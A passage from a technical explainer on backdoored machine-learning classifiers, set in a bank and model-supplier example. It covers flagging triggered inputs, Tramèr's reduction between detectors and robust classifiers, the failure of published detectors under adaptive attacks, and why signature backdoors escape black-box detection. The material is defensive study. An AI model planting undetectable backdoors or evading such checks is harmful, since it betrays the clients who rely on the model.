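If each classifier is wrong 5% of the time, the bank flags at most 10% of ordinary applications. The rate is lower if both classifiers make some of the same mistakes. The bank can measure this rate on old applications without knowing their labels, because it only has to count disagreements.

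Now suppose Snoogle has sold a trigger. If the bank raises no flag, the delivered answer equals the mitigated one, which Snoogle doesn't control. The check can therefore miss a trigger only when the backdoor gives the same answer as a canonical clean model. That answer may be wrong, but the bank would have got it even without Snoogle's interference.

Most flags would be false alarms. If ten of 10,000 applications contained a trigger, the bank might flag about 1,000 applications, and only about one in 100 of those would contain a trigger. The bank can use the flags to choose which applications to investigate, but it does not need them to make its decisions because it already has the mitigated answer for each application.

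Detection and mitigation are more closely linked for numerical scores. The linear mitigation theorem assumes that the delivered score is very close to a linear function on at least 98% of inputs (the model may be inaccurate on 1%, and the linear function may not fit the true labels on another 1%). The cleaned score is within $\delta$ of that function everywhere, where $\delta$ is now the allowed error in the score. With 100 input numbers and $\delta=0.1$, the bank can flag every application whose delivered and cleaned scores differ by more than 0.1001. This flags at most about 2% of ordinary applications and catches practically every delivered score that is more than 0.2001 from the linear function. The bank can do this only if the delivered model meets the theorem's extreme accuracy requirement.

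### From a flag back to an answer

Turning a detector into a mitigation is harder than the reverse. A bank that has only a detector could flip every flagged decision, but if the model is wrong 5% of the time and the detector flags 10% of ordinary applications, this could raise the error rate to 15%.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a better method for attacks that change the input by a limited distance. Take a classifier that may refuse to answer. It is robust with detection at $x$, up to distance $r$, if it labels $x$ itself correctly and either refuses or correctly labels every input within $r$ of $x$. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that always answers and resists changes up to $r/2$:

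1. If the detector accepts the input $\hat x$, use the label it gives.
2. If it refuses, search for an input within $r/2$ of $\hat x$ that it accepts, and use that input's label. If there is none, guess.

To see why this works, suppose somebody has moved $x$ by at most $r/2$ to get $\hat x$. The search will find at least one input, because the detector accepts $x$, which is within $r/2$ of $\hat x$. Any input it finds lies within $r/2+r/2=r$ of $x$, and the detector correctly labels every input it accepts in that region. For example, if the detector doesn't accept a request for $25,013 but accepts one for $25,000 and labels it as one to turn down, the bank turns down the original request too.

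Error-correcting codes work the same way. A code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many, by replacing a garbled message with the nearest valid one.

Conversely, a classifier that resists changes up to $r/2$ can be turned into a detector that resists changes up to $r$. The detector refuses $\hat x$ if any input within $r/2$ of it gets a different label. It also refuses ordinary inputs within $r/2$ of a decision boundary, so its accuracy on ordinary inputs may fall to the original classifier's accuracy under attack.

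Both constructions use a finished model and need no more training data, but the search can be infeasible. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 4 brightness levels in either direction, there are about $10^{2{,}931}$ images to consider, and no known shortcut is guaranteed to find an accepted one for a neural network. But a search over the last three digits of a loan amount takes at most 1,000 queries.

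Gluch and Goldwasser need neither this extra computation nor a limit on how far the attacker moves the input. However, their mitigation may refuse to answer, while Tramèr's classifier must label every input. Their result is enough for a bank that can pass flagged applications to staff, but an automated system that must always answer has to solve the harder problem of labelling every input.

Tramèr's proof depends only on how the detector behaves, so it holds no matter who trained the model inside the detector. A bank with a detector that catches every trigger within distance $r$ could use the search to neutralise triggers up to $r/2$. But the bank can't verify that its detector is that good, because it can test only the triggers it knows about.

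Published test results are weak evidence that a detector is robust. Tramèr converted the claims for 14 detectors into claims about classifiers, and 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector reportedly achieved 75% accuracy against changes of Euclidean length 2.9. If that were true, a search using the detector would give a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of length 1.45, while the best classifier at the time achieved 30%. Most of the detectors had been tested only against attacks that didn't adapt to them, and stronger attacks later broke many.

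Tramèr thinks the implied classifier is unlikely to beat practical ones just because it uses an impractical amount of computation, as a defender of these claims could argue. Practical classifiers seem to be limited by a shortage of data instead. Training on adversarial examples already produces networks that resist every attack tried on their CIFAR-10 training images, yet they do much worse on new images. Results backed by proofs also fit the predicted factor of two. One certified classifier reached 39% accuracy against changes of up to 4 brightness levels per colour value, and a certified detector reached 37% against changes of up to 8.

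The reduction doesn't cover the sticker on the stop sign because it requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, doesn't satisfy it.

### Why the flags don't expose a backdoored model

These constructions flag individual inputs. When Snoogle delivers the model, the bank has no triggered applications, so it can compare $\tilde f$ with $g$ only on applications it draws or makes up.

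This comparison can't reveal an undetectable backdoor. The mitigated classifier has almost the same distribution whether or not Snoogle cheated, and the delivered model gives almost the same answers on ordinary applications in both cases. If the two models disagree on 8% of applications when Snoogle is honest, they also disagree on about 8% when it is dishonest. A cleverer search for suspicious disagreements would fail too, because running the mitigation, searching for disagreements and giving a verdict is itself an efficient test of the model, and every such test has negligible advantage.

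Even for classifiers, mitigation can therefore be possible when detecting a backdoored model is not. Suppose that the correct labels follow a simple rule based on a few yes-or-no answers, that all combinations of answers are equally likely, and that the form is long enough to hold a signature. Snoogle delivers an accurate classifier with a signature check attached as a backdoor. No efficient black-box test can detect the backdoor, but the global mitigator of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can build a clean classifier from queries and trusted examples. If all providers, including honest ones, obfuscated their models, inspecting the model file wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, but the mitigator would still work because it only queries the model.

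Input detection can't be separated from mitigation in this way, because a client who has clean answers can always compare them with the delivered classifier's answers and flag the inputs where they differ. This method may detect backdoored inputs poorly if either classifier makes many mistakes, but it doesn't require the backdoor to be detectable in the model.

Even a triggered application may not settle whether Snoogle cheated, because an honest model would also sometimes disagree with the mitigated one. A cluster of flags among one broker's customers would be more suspicious, but the 10% limit is an average over all applications, and an honest model could exceed it within a small group. A bank could prove a Fourier backdoor if it had the same application from before and after the change. For the signature backdoor, a bank with only black-box access would still have to rule out an ordinary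 adversarial example.
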